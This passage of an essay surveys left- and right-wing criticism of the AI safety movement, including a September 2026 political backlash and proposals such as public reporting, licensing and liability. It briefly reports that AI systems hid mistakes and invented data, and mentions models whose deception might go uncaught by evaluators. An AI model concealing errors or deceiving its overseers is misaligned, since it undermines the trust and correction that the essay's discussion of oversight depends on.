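Someone who accepts the last column could prefer a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a million people today. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to this reasoning in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They argue that the calculation treats the probabilities like the odds of a coin toss, although they are experts' personal judgements about something unprecedented. It also leaves out dignity and rights, which have no natural number attached, so a method that looks neutral ends up favouring utilitarians. The method may also neglect dangers with complicated causes. For example, violations of human rights could weaken democracy and leave countries unable to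 cooperate against a real threat to humanity's survival.

AlgorithmWatch would instead assess how AI systems affect fundamental rights, give affected communities a say in decisions, and investigate harms such as discrimination and the working conditions of people who train AI. It says that it takes long-term risks seriously and that future people matter.

These are good objections to strong longtermism, but they weaken the case for AI safety less, because a 1% risk of extinction is serious even if only people alive today count. Many advocates think the risk is far higher. Brennan adds in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that hardly anyone devotes a career to AI safety because of a one-in-a-billion risk, and that people do it because they expect powerful AI soon and think it could well be deadly. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts and that the philosophy barely matters.

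That is mostly right, though longtermism can be decisive for someone who thinks the danger is remote. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on about 60 interviews for its case study of AI safety. One graduate student in computer science had rejected the arguments for working on AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking more about population ethics, which deals with the value of lives that might or might not come to exist.

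It is easier to test whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) studied 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants consistently gave priority to current threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses, even when shown apocalyptic warnings. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, argues that this refutes the distraction argument.

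It refutes only the part about public opinion. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists talent and funding among the resources that existential risk may draw away from present harms. People can worry about both, but foundations have limited money and Senate committees have limited time for hearings. Ahmed told Hendrix that rules against AI-assisted bioweapons might take years of effort to prevent something that would never have happened. But that is true of any precaution, and if no disaster happens, no one can tell whether the precaution prevented it or made no difference. Her argument depends on the danger being small, which is a factual question.

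Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compared the harms covered by SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, and the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The bill mainly addressed mass casualties and very large financial damage, while the Blueprint included discrimination and biased decisions by systems that are working as intended. An AI model could therefore satisfy one and still contribute to harms the other addresses, such as discrimination against job applicants or a disaster. Wang asks "safety for whom?" and wants stronger employment laws to protect workers from automation.

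SB 1047 was narrow, but a narrow law doesn't prevent a legislature from also passing one on hiring software. The comparison supports the left's criticism only if laws on catastrophic risk are being passed in place of laws on discrimination and labour, and Wang doesn't show that.

### Experts and voters

Critics on the left argue that AI safety tends towards technocracy, meaning government by people with technical knowledge instead of by voters or their representatives.

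Taillandier and colleagues examined how Open Philanthropy came to treat AI risk as a priority. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly because few people better qualified than him to judge its work had endorsed it. Open Philanthropy later conducted what it called a "shallow investigation", which consisted of informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm about global catastrophes. By 2016, Karnofsky had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the subject than Nick Bostrom or the institute's staff.

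Karnofsky may have been right that universities had neglected the question, but he removed a check when he no longer expected outside specialists to confirm the institute's claims. Taillandier and colleagues found that effective altruists often doubt their own expertise. One interviewee said of the movement's main advocates that "everybody is self-taught".

Better-trained experts would address the critics' complaint that AI safety's experts lack proper training, but not their complaint that experts shouldn't be making these choices at all.

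Burrell takes the second view. She has a computer science degree, but she told Hendrix that it is dangerous to let technologists make all the decisions just because AI seems complicated. She wants policymakers to hear from people with more varied jobs, incomes and experiences. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said this is difficult and had no solution to offer. Researchers have good methods for finding out what a neighbourhood or a profession needs, but those methods work locally, and the companies building AI want the same system to serve everyone in the world.

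Cremer and Kemp propose assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would discuss policies on existential risk and approve or reject them. They think this would be fairer, since everyone bears the risk, and would also produce better decisions. For the second claim they rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in a mathematical model that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a less varied group whose members are individually more accurate. However, the model assumes that the group can recognise a better answer once somebody finds it, which is a strong assumption when the question is how likely a new technology is to kill everyone.

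Cremer and Kemp also cite evidence of democratic restraint. Democracies prevent famines, and citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures. They also mention the common complaint that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If citizens were equally cautious about AI, assemblies might demand stricter controls than most experts do, which many safety advocates would welcome.

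The history of nuclear weapons gives the charge of technocracy more support. Cremer and Kemp argue that fear of a sudden nuclear war justified letting the US president alone order a launch, and led to secrecy that weakened democratic control over the armed forces. This is an example of what they call securitisation, in which a subject moves from ordinary politics into national security, where unelected officials have more influence. Warnings about AI could have the same effect even if nobody giving them wants it.

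The charge fits some safety proposals much better than others. A law that makes companies publish their test results gives voters more information, and Cullen O'Keefe's plan would have Congress approve the government's most sensitive uses of AI. A licensing agency, by contrast, would leave important decisions to specialists. The draft treaty for a worldwide halt would too, because ending the halt would depend partly on experts' agreement. How much risk to accept in ending it is partly a question of values, which expertise in computer science can't settle.

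But nobody elected the company executives who make these decisions now. A licensing agency created by a legislature would at least answer to officials voters can remove.

### Does intellectual ancestry determine policy?

The best-known criticism from the left traces AI safety back to eugenics. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, had already accused the movement of creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. In 2024, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who had spent ten years among the people they now criticise, developed this into a theory about seven overlapping ideologies. They call them TESCREAL:

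- Transhumanism
- Extropianism, which looks forward to space settlement and many kinds of posthuman mind
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that people will soon create superhuman intelligence
- Cosmism, in its modern form a close relative of extropianism
- Rationalism, meaning the community around LessWrong
- Effective altruism
- Longtermism

According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres drew their evidence in *The TESCREAL Bundle* from the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and their funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They argue that the seven ideologies share a history going back to the twentieth-century eugenicists who first developed transhumanism. The ideologies also share, they say, many members, a belief that AI will bring either paradise or doom, and discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ.

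Gebru and Torres conclude that trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inherently unsafe, because nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. They want developers to build systems for specific, well-defined tasks instead. They also think talk of existential risk lets companies call themselves safety organisations while releasing harmful products, concentrating power and exploiting workers. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, accuses the movement to build AGI of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

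The accusation is much more plausible against a company that sells AI than against a campaigner who wants the company to stop. It also has little to do with eugenics. Quotations from leading figures can show that some of them held ugly views, but they can't show how common those views are. To avoid the genetic fallacy, Gebru and Torres would have to identify something in the policy that only makes sense given its intellectual ancestry.

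Brennan's best counterexample is the disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen. Gebru and Torres count both as TESCREAL thinkers. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen says that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths it could have prevented. They share assumptions about how important AI will be, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections, but they favor opposite policies.

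The same intellectual tradition has also supported different policies at different times, so it doesn't determine which policies safety advocates propose. In 2021, Cremer and Kemp complained that scholars of existential risk rarely considered stopping dangerous technology. The complaint was fair at the time, but two years later prominent safety advocates were calling for a pause or a complete halt.

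Torres partly answers this. They told Hendrix that even the most extreme "doomers" want superhuman AI as soon as possible but think the world isn't ready for it. The draft treaty fits that description fairly well, since its title refers to the "premature" creation of superintelligence and its text describes how the halt might end. Someone who saw nothing to gain from superintelligence might prefer a permanent ban. So advocates' intellectual ancestry may influence what they want to happen after a halt, even if it explains little about why they want one now.

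The suggestion that AI safety is market-friendly is weaker. Loi and colleagues say that longtermists focus on risks that don't threaten companies' current business or their investors' returns. That may be true of funding for technical research, but a halt on training would devastate the leading AI companies. Even mild talk of slowing down can cost investors money. Futrelle's *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (2026) reports that chip stocks plunged in September 2026 after Dario Amodei discussed the need to "pace" AI development, and that President Trump then denounced AI risk as a hoax.

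Futrelle, writing in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, has no affection for effective altruism, which he says turned from charity into "something considerably stranger". But he ridicules right-wing commentators who accuse "far-left" Silicon Valley billionaires of promoting it, because he doubts such billionaires exist. He says Trump's main motive is to protect the AI spending that supports the stock market. If so, the administration sees the movement's ideas as a threat to investors, which is hard to reconcile with the view that those ideas serve investors' interests.

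### Where the two sides agree

Some measures would satisfy both safety advocates and their critics on the left. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* pairs the ethics camp's work on transparency with the safety camp's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Both deal with systems that nobody fully understands. Outside audits are another example, because an auditor with access to a model can test it for racial bias as well as for knowledge of pathogens. The overlap is only partial, since a test for one does not measure the other and somebody has to decide which to fund.

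Safety advocates also have a tactical reason to care about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. It also says that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns. A critic might reasonably wonder whether advocates who adopt these messages will also fight for the workers they mention.

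Parts of the left have moved towards the advocates. Bernie Sanders and Zohran Mamdani's former campaign manager both take AI safety seriously without relying on a theory about trillions of future people. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. Brennan asks how anyone could enforce it without at least threatening military force, which Torres has condemned in Yudkowsky's proposal.

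Labour and ownership remain the biggest gap. A treaty that stopped the training of larger models would not help the poorly paid workers who label data for existing ones. Most of the critics' own remedies, including citizens' assemblies, rights assessments and narrower AI systems, also do not require public ownership of any laboratory.

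## The criticism from the right: progressive and globalist politics

Critics on the right also accuse AI safety advocates of wanting unelected experts to rule, but they describe those experts as left-wing. The tech right and the Trump administration claim that "safety" is a cover for progressive control of speech, that its supporters put humanity before the United States, and that a self-appointed elite wants to restrict everyone else's access to AI. Versions of these charges had circulated for years before the federal government took them up in September 2026.

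### The September 2026 campaign

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives large models most of their abilities. *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that two safety researchers from Google DeepMind soon announced that they had left too. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk called for slower development.

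David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-hosts the technology investors' podcast *All-In*, was among the first to object. He spent a year as Trump's AI "czar" and now co-chairs the president's science council. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that the hosts spent much of their next episode describing the alarm as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), Sacks then suggested that Coxon's resignation was itself "orchestrated".

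On 14 September, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview at the podcast's conference, and told the audience that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax. In an essay published the same day in *The Free Press*, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, blamed effective altruism (EA) for the panic. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). The department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply chain risk earlier in the year. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) had reported in Semafor that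 the administration had cast effective altruists as the enemy.

The following week, a memo by a political adviser to Trump from outside the government circulated in the White House, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and the convicted crypto founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and named Amodei as one of the people who built the EA network. Amodei denies being a member of the movement, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, says she doesn't identify with the term EA. Anthropic's early staff and funders did have close ties to the movement.

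The administration wanted to protect the stock market and also feared losing ground to China, as Forlini reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). But neither motive explains why it singled out effective altruists. Their left-leaning politics made them an easy target, and Leicht had earlier suggested that attacking them is also safe because no Republican politicians are effective altruists. If Sacks were equally scornful of people who worry about jobs or children's mental health, he would start a fight with powerful members of his own party.

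It is hard to tell whether Coxon's resignation was orchestrated, but a planned media tour wouldn't make the warning false. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses* argued that Coxon had clearly joined Anthropic intending to quit, since he was new to the company and lacked an impressive technical background. A short stay is weak evidence of a plot, and three years of research at two leading laboratories is a respectable background. The detail about his research comes from Duncan, who is no ally of the safety movement and whose essay is a long attack on the rationalist community. Coxon also says he left before his Anthropic shares vested, which counts against a financial motive.

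### Who spread the attacks

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) accused the critics themselves of orchestration. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, all of which spiked just after Coxon resigned. Some posts called EA a "doomer cult", tied AI safety to the "woke left", or attacked the evaluation group METR. Others argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

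Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or industry-backed political groups such as Leading the Future. Johnston concluded that when critics accuse safety advocates of running a well-funded influence campaign, the description largely fits the critics themselves.

The data support a weaker conclusion. Johnston chose the accounts because they were spreading the attacks, so the sample can't show what share of the criticism came from people with industry ties. A sudden spike doesn't prove coordination either, since everyone was reacting to the same news. Some of the most frequent posters had no known link to the industry, and a few were on the left. Johnston also has a side in the dispute as the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct. The group runs Model Republic, where the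 analysis appeared.

Payments would be better evidence than timing that the backlash was organised. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't disclose any payment, but one did and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. If Model Republic is right, part of the backlash was paid for, which is a good reason to give less weight to how many people repeat an argument, but not to dismiss the argument itself.

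### Rules on speech and rules on catastrophe

The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* predicts that AI companies would introduce censorship gradually under a progressive administration. They would widen their definition of harmful content until doubts about climate policy or the integrity of elections counted as dangerous, by making thousands of small changes to training data and safety rules that the public would never see.

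The fear has some basis. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers because Google had tuned it to show a range of people and had not made exceptions for historical scenes. AI companies also use "safety" for aims as different as keeping a chatbot from using slurs and keeping it from helping someone make a pathogen. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included both testing requirements for the most powerful models and measures against discrimination.

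Still, the rules themselves are easy to tell apart:

| Rule | Target | Effect on political speech |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish tests of whether a model can help make weapons | Catastrophe | Almost none |
| A regulator may block a model that can help make a pathogen | Catastrophe | Little, unless officials stretch the definition of danger |
| Chatbots must not spread misinformation | Speech | Direct, because somebody has to decide what is true |
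| Federal agencies may buy only ideologically neutral chatbots | Speech | Direct, but limited to what the government buys |

Most of the safety advocates' main proposals resemble the first two rows, and the charge of thought control is wrong about such laws. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, for example, had nothing to do with opinions about elections.

The criticism is more plausible as a prediction. Developers use much the same training methods to make a model refuse a question about nerve gas as to make it refuse one about immigration, so an agency that supervised the first kind of refusal would know how to ask for the second, and might have the leverage to do so. Dean Ball tells a similar story, in which a safety agency ends up protecting public schools. The obvious safeguard is to write a short list of dangers into the law, as Amodei proposes.

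The last row of the table is the Trump administration's own policy, a July 2025 order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A government may reasonably set terms for what it buys, but officials must then decide what counts as neutral. Large companies would also rather not build a separate model for every customer, so the government's terms could affect the models everyone else uses. Anyone who fears that Democrats would use AI rules to control speech has reason to worry about this order as a precedent.

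### Humanity before nation

*The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), published in *The Free Press*, describes EA as a universalist, utilitarian philosophy that gives no precedence to the United States or even to the human species. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* predicts that EA's utopia would mean "dissolving America in the name of humanity". William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, writes in a *Compact* essay also titled *Misanthropic Altruism* that the AI the government buys must serve the American people, "not some present or future humanity".

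Sankar is broadly right about the philosophy. Many effective altruists think a stranger's life abroad matters as much as a neighbour's, and some extend their concern to shrimp. But the case for preventing an AI catastrophe doesn't depend on these views. The United States has about 340 million people, so a measure that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 3.4 million Americans in expectation, without counting foreigners, animals or future people.

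Nationalism matters more to the question of how much of its lead the United States should give up. Someone who values everyone equally might accept a treaty that let China catch up if it made extinction much less likely, but a nationalist who thinks Chinese domination would be almost as bad as extinction might refuse. An older op-ed from the Daily Caller News Foundation argues that effective altruists strengthen the Chinese Communist Party, because Huawei gains whenever regulation restricts American companies. This is a serious objection to a pause by the United States alone, but a weaker one to a treaty that also binds China, provided inspectors can catch cheating. It also assumes that Americans could control the AI they had raced to build, which safety advocates doubt.

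In *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, the conservative columnist Daniel Greenfield (2026) offers more specific evidence of globalism. He points out that Bernie Sanders held an event with Chinese professors who had worked on their country's AI governance, and that the Future of Life Institute proposed a fellowship on cooperation between the United States and China. A coalition based in Rome wants a global organisation with "exclusive control over all potentially dangerous AI research". Such an organisation would limit American sovereignty, and its supporters should admit that. But negotiating with a rival isn't the same as siding with it. Ronald Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles and let each country inspect the other's bases.

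The charge of globalism fits poorly with the debate over export policy, where the people accused of it often take the harder line against China. Amodei has long argued for strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Steve Bannon wants to cut China off entirely. By Leicht's account, officials from the tech right resisted stricter controls. They argue that exports keep other countries dependent on American technology, so they too can claim to put the nation first.

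### The vanguard

Sankar compares effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who claimed special insight into the future and the right to make everyone else comply. The essay describes "overlapping institutions and fortunes" behind the movement. Pirate Wires adds that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and expects billions of dollars to flow through effective altruist institutions as a result.

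Critics on the left and Richard Ngo had already raised much of this complaint, and a small network of donors does fund a large part of the work. Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 made its founders' money a more pressing question.

The comparison fails on method because Lenin's party seized power and banned its rivals, while safety advocates mostly ask legislatures for laws that later legislatures can repeal. The worry also isn't confined to a vanguard. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. People who share the worry may still reject the advocates' remedies.

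The charge of rule by a clique also applies to the tech right. Basu reports that Sacks and a fellow *All-In* host, David Friedberg, sit on the president's science council alongside Marc Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House in May 2026, officials considered a 90-day review of powerful models before release. Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected that 90 days was far too long. A White House spokesperson said that the president listens to a variety of experts and that his openness to technology leaders has widened America's lead.

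Sankar and Sacks both have a commercial interest in AI policy. Palantir builds its products around other companies' models, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* that it still works with Anthropic, the company at the centre of the attacks. Sankar therefore has a business reason to want models with few restrictions, but also one to stay on good terms with a supplier. Sacks has invested heavily in AI and cryptocurrency, and the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning watchdog group, accuses him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering policy to the industry's benefit.

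Critics on the right also disagree about what safety advocates want. Sankar describes them as believers who want to direct the future. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) treats Anthropic's flotation as the culmination of a years-long effort to amplify fear and rig the industry's rules in its favour. A company could have both motives.

Only some of the advocates' proposals would restrict access to AI. Transparency laws take nothing away from users, but licensing could delay or block a model, and a cap on privately owned chips would stop most people from training a large one. Thibeau wants the government to favour open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that the country never depends on AI a few laboratories can withhold. This would reduce the laboratories' power, a goal many safety advocates share, but nobody can recall an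 open-weight model if it turns out to be dangerous.

### How AI safety acquired a party label

In 2023 and 2024, advocates who wanted federal action worked mainly with the administration in office, which was Biden's. They got an executive order and a new AI Safety Institute. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, claiming that it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

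Some advocates now regard the order as a mistake. It needed no Republican votes, so no Republican had a stake in defending it. These advocates would have insisted on sponsors from both parties. The order also did little to prevent a catastrophe, since a company could report that its model seemed risky and release it anyway. Others reply that Congress seemed unlikely to act soon, and that the order helped make safety testing normal in the laboratories.

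Critics apply the label to Anthropic in particular. Curi and Caputo report that the White House and its allies think the company employs too many Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians". They also report that officials advised against a meeting with Trump because Amodei was "a little too weird".

Working with Biden probably made the label easier to attach to AI safety advocates. But many Republicans would have opposed new regulation anyway, and Trump set out to undo Biden's work in many fields. His government's brief interest in reviewing models before release suggests that Republican opposition wasn't fixed. Democrats weren't united either. California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, and a Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy". The timing also points to a more immediate cause than Biden's order. The campaign against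 EA came nearly three years after the order, but Trump called Huang only six days after Coxon resigned.

Basu reports that people in AI laboratories fear that warnings about catastrophe will come to sound like opposition to Trump. Conservatives who worry about AI would then have to choose between that worry and their party. According to Forlini, public hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. The campaign may have had nothing to do with the increase, because the news in those weeks was full of resignations and accidents.

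### Conservative arguments for AI safety

AE Studio, the company behind the survey of alignment researchers, tried to avert this choice. In November 2024, shortly after Trump's election, it published *Making a conservative case for alignment*, which argued that keeping humans in charge of their own future is conservative in the most basic sense, and that alignment research can make AI more useful as well as safer, which would help the United States compete. The second argument suits a government that wants to win a race. However, it is a much better argument for funding research than for slowing down, and more useful AI might even speed the race up.

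Others have made the case to conservative audiences in person. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference* describes a speech called "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything", given in a session on AI and the American soul. The speaker went partly to build a coalition, so the talk is better evidence of what advocates hope conservatives will accept than of what conservatives already think.

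Religious conservatives have their own reasons for concern about AI. In May 2025, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez urged Trump to support useful AI tools but not autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. *Trump, Anthropic, and What We Should Fear from AI*, published in Chronicles, criticizes Dean Ball for saying that making an AI moral is not very different from teaching a child to be moral. The magazine's columnist was appalled that a father could think so, and accused Ball of believing that engineers can make souls. Ball opposes a central AI regulator, so this complaint doesn't follow the usual divide over AI regulation. Solving the alignment problem wouldn't resolve it either, because someone who thinks superintelligence degrades human beings might want it banned even if it were safe.

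In *Don't Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, George Rasley, the editor of Conservative HQ, takes seriously OpenAI's reports that its systems hid mistakes and invented data, but he rejects the people who make the case for AI safety. He calls METR, which Amodei wanted as a watchdog, a group of globalists who believe in open borders and "genderless pronouns". He would be less wary of the rush to develop AI if a model took the Ten Commandments, the Bible and the Constitution among its highest values. The METR staff's views on immigration have no bearing on whether they can tell when a model is lying, but they do affect whether conservatives will trust the findings. This is a practical argument for having several evaluators with different politics.

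Bannon makes a populist and nationalist case against the AI billionaires, and he signed a Future of Life Institute statement alongside Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, who served in Democratic administrations. Greenfield faults him for signing with them, but it is at least as reasonable to treat his signature as evidence against the claim that the cause is progressive. Republican senators have also shown interest in AI safety. Leicht mentions the safety provisions in a bill by Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, but warns that it is politically far easier for a senator to propose a bill with little chance of passing than to govern by it.

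Trump has since also attacked critics on his own side. In October 2026 he called people who hold out against AI "THE ENEMY". Kyrylenko (2026) objected in *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics* that technological ambitions don't override constitutional rights. The article appeared in *The New American*, the magazine of the John Birch Society, which has campaigned against world government for decades.

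## How views of state and market show up in institutional designs

People who want protection from dangerous AI disagree about who should provide it. Their answers range from journalists who read companies' safety reports to a single laboratory under the United Nations. The proposals come from a democratic socialist, several libertarians and the chief executive of Anthropic, among others. Four questions help compare them: who decides, with what power, whom supporters have to trust, and what happens if they trust the wrong people.

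### Public reporting

Daniel Kokotajlo's minimal proposal, the public reporting rule meant to prevent secret projects, gives officials very little to do. In the discussion under *AI regulation is unsafe*, he said the published reports might reveal that a company had trained its model on human feedback and assumed the training worked because nobody had caught the model deceiving anyone. Kokotajlo considers that reasoning poor, and his rule would at least let the public see that the company had no better argument.

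The company still decides whether to go ahead, so supporters have to trust journalists, outside researchers and voters to spot a bad argument and object publicly.

California has had a milder law of this kind, SB 53, since September 2025. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. They also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, but the public can't read them. Kokotajlo worried most about secret projects, and for those Californians have to rely on officials. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will matter for the rest of the country and abroad. The revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies, though Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such thresholds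 do.

### Licensing and the power to block a model

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would not have required companies to ask the state for permission, although it is often remembered as a licensing law. A developer that spent more than $100 million on a model and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care, hire an auditor every year and keep the ability to shut the model down. Developers would have decided for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release, and the state's attorney general could have sued those that judged badly. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, and Governor Gavin Newsom are both Democrats. Newsom vetoed it partly because he thought smaller models could be just as dangerous.

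Ball thinks rules based on a model's size will soon be outdated. Companies now update their models almost weekly. Many thresholds written for an earlier training method would have missed the first reasoning models, which were trained to work through a problem at length before answering, even though they were among the most capable systems in the world. Ball also expects the cost of an expensive ability to fall by about 90% within a year. At that rate, an ability that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in two years, far below SB 1047's threshold. He would rather have oversight cover the whole company, including its research practices and the models it never releases.

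Dario Amodei's plan of 30 November 2026 asks for much more than SB 1047 did. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what he wants in a law:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or private testers they license, check each model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and the government can block its training, internal use or release.
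- Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies wait before they use a much more capable model to help build its successors.
- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. To slow the whole industry, he would now rather limit how capable a model can be without matching safeguards than limit computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, observes that this comes close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no disaster was imminent. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares the embedded evaluators to bank examiners who work on site. When Amodei first asked for binding tests, in June, he compared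 them to the Federal Aviation Administration's inspections of aircraft before they fly, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

None of this rests on a general preference for government intervention. In January 2026, Amodei advised officials to "intervene as surgically as possible", and Lawfare found that he reserved intervention for market failures, where companies can't solve a problem by acting alone. Amodei's June essay compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. His complaint that they are slow is milder than the criticism public choice theorists make.

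He also limits how much depends on any one agency. Decisions to block a model would have to follow "a well-defined administrative process". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that federal law should mostly be a floor that states can build on, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable if its carelessness hurts someone. If the agency became too lenient, state legislatures and courts could still act. A frontier developer's blueprint from June 2026 would instead have Congress copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois and then forbid states to add their own, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as "reverse federalism". A captured agency would do more damage under that arrangement, because states could not compensate with their own laws.

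David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but the businesses now building many small custom models could not. This would be a strong objection to a law covering every model, but Amodei's tests are for frontier models, so they would exclude most small custom ones. Setting that boundary is hard because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that covered those would burden the companies Sacks has in mind.

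Critics who think companies shouldn't set the pace at all have a different worry. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares. Amodei partly agrees. He says self-regulation by large technology companies isn't a complete solution, because a single defector could endanger everyone. OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but by Parekh's account it named no government role or means of enforcement, which left open who would decide.

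The US government, meanwhile, has ended up with something like licensing without a law. President Trump's order of June 2026 expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, had described the result as a de facto licensing system and asked which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. If he is right, an administration opposed to licensing has created a licensing system with fewer safeguards than Amodei's, because a company can't show that officials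 have broken a rule that outsiders haven't seen.

### Liability and insurance

Liability leaves a company free to build what it likes, but if the law requires the company to buy insurance, an insurer will want to know how careful it is before setting a price. This approach requires judges and juries who can work out who caused an accident, and insurers who can estimate its likelihood beforehand, but not a regulator who understands AI.

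The trouble, as Nate Soares argued about insurance, is that the worst accidents leave nobody able to pay or nobody left to sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a way round this. Courts would add punitive damages to smaller accidents that do reach them, to reflect the larger disaster the company had risked. Roughly:

extra damages = expected harm that no court could ever collect ÷ chance of a smaller accident that ends up in court

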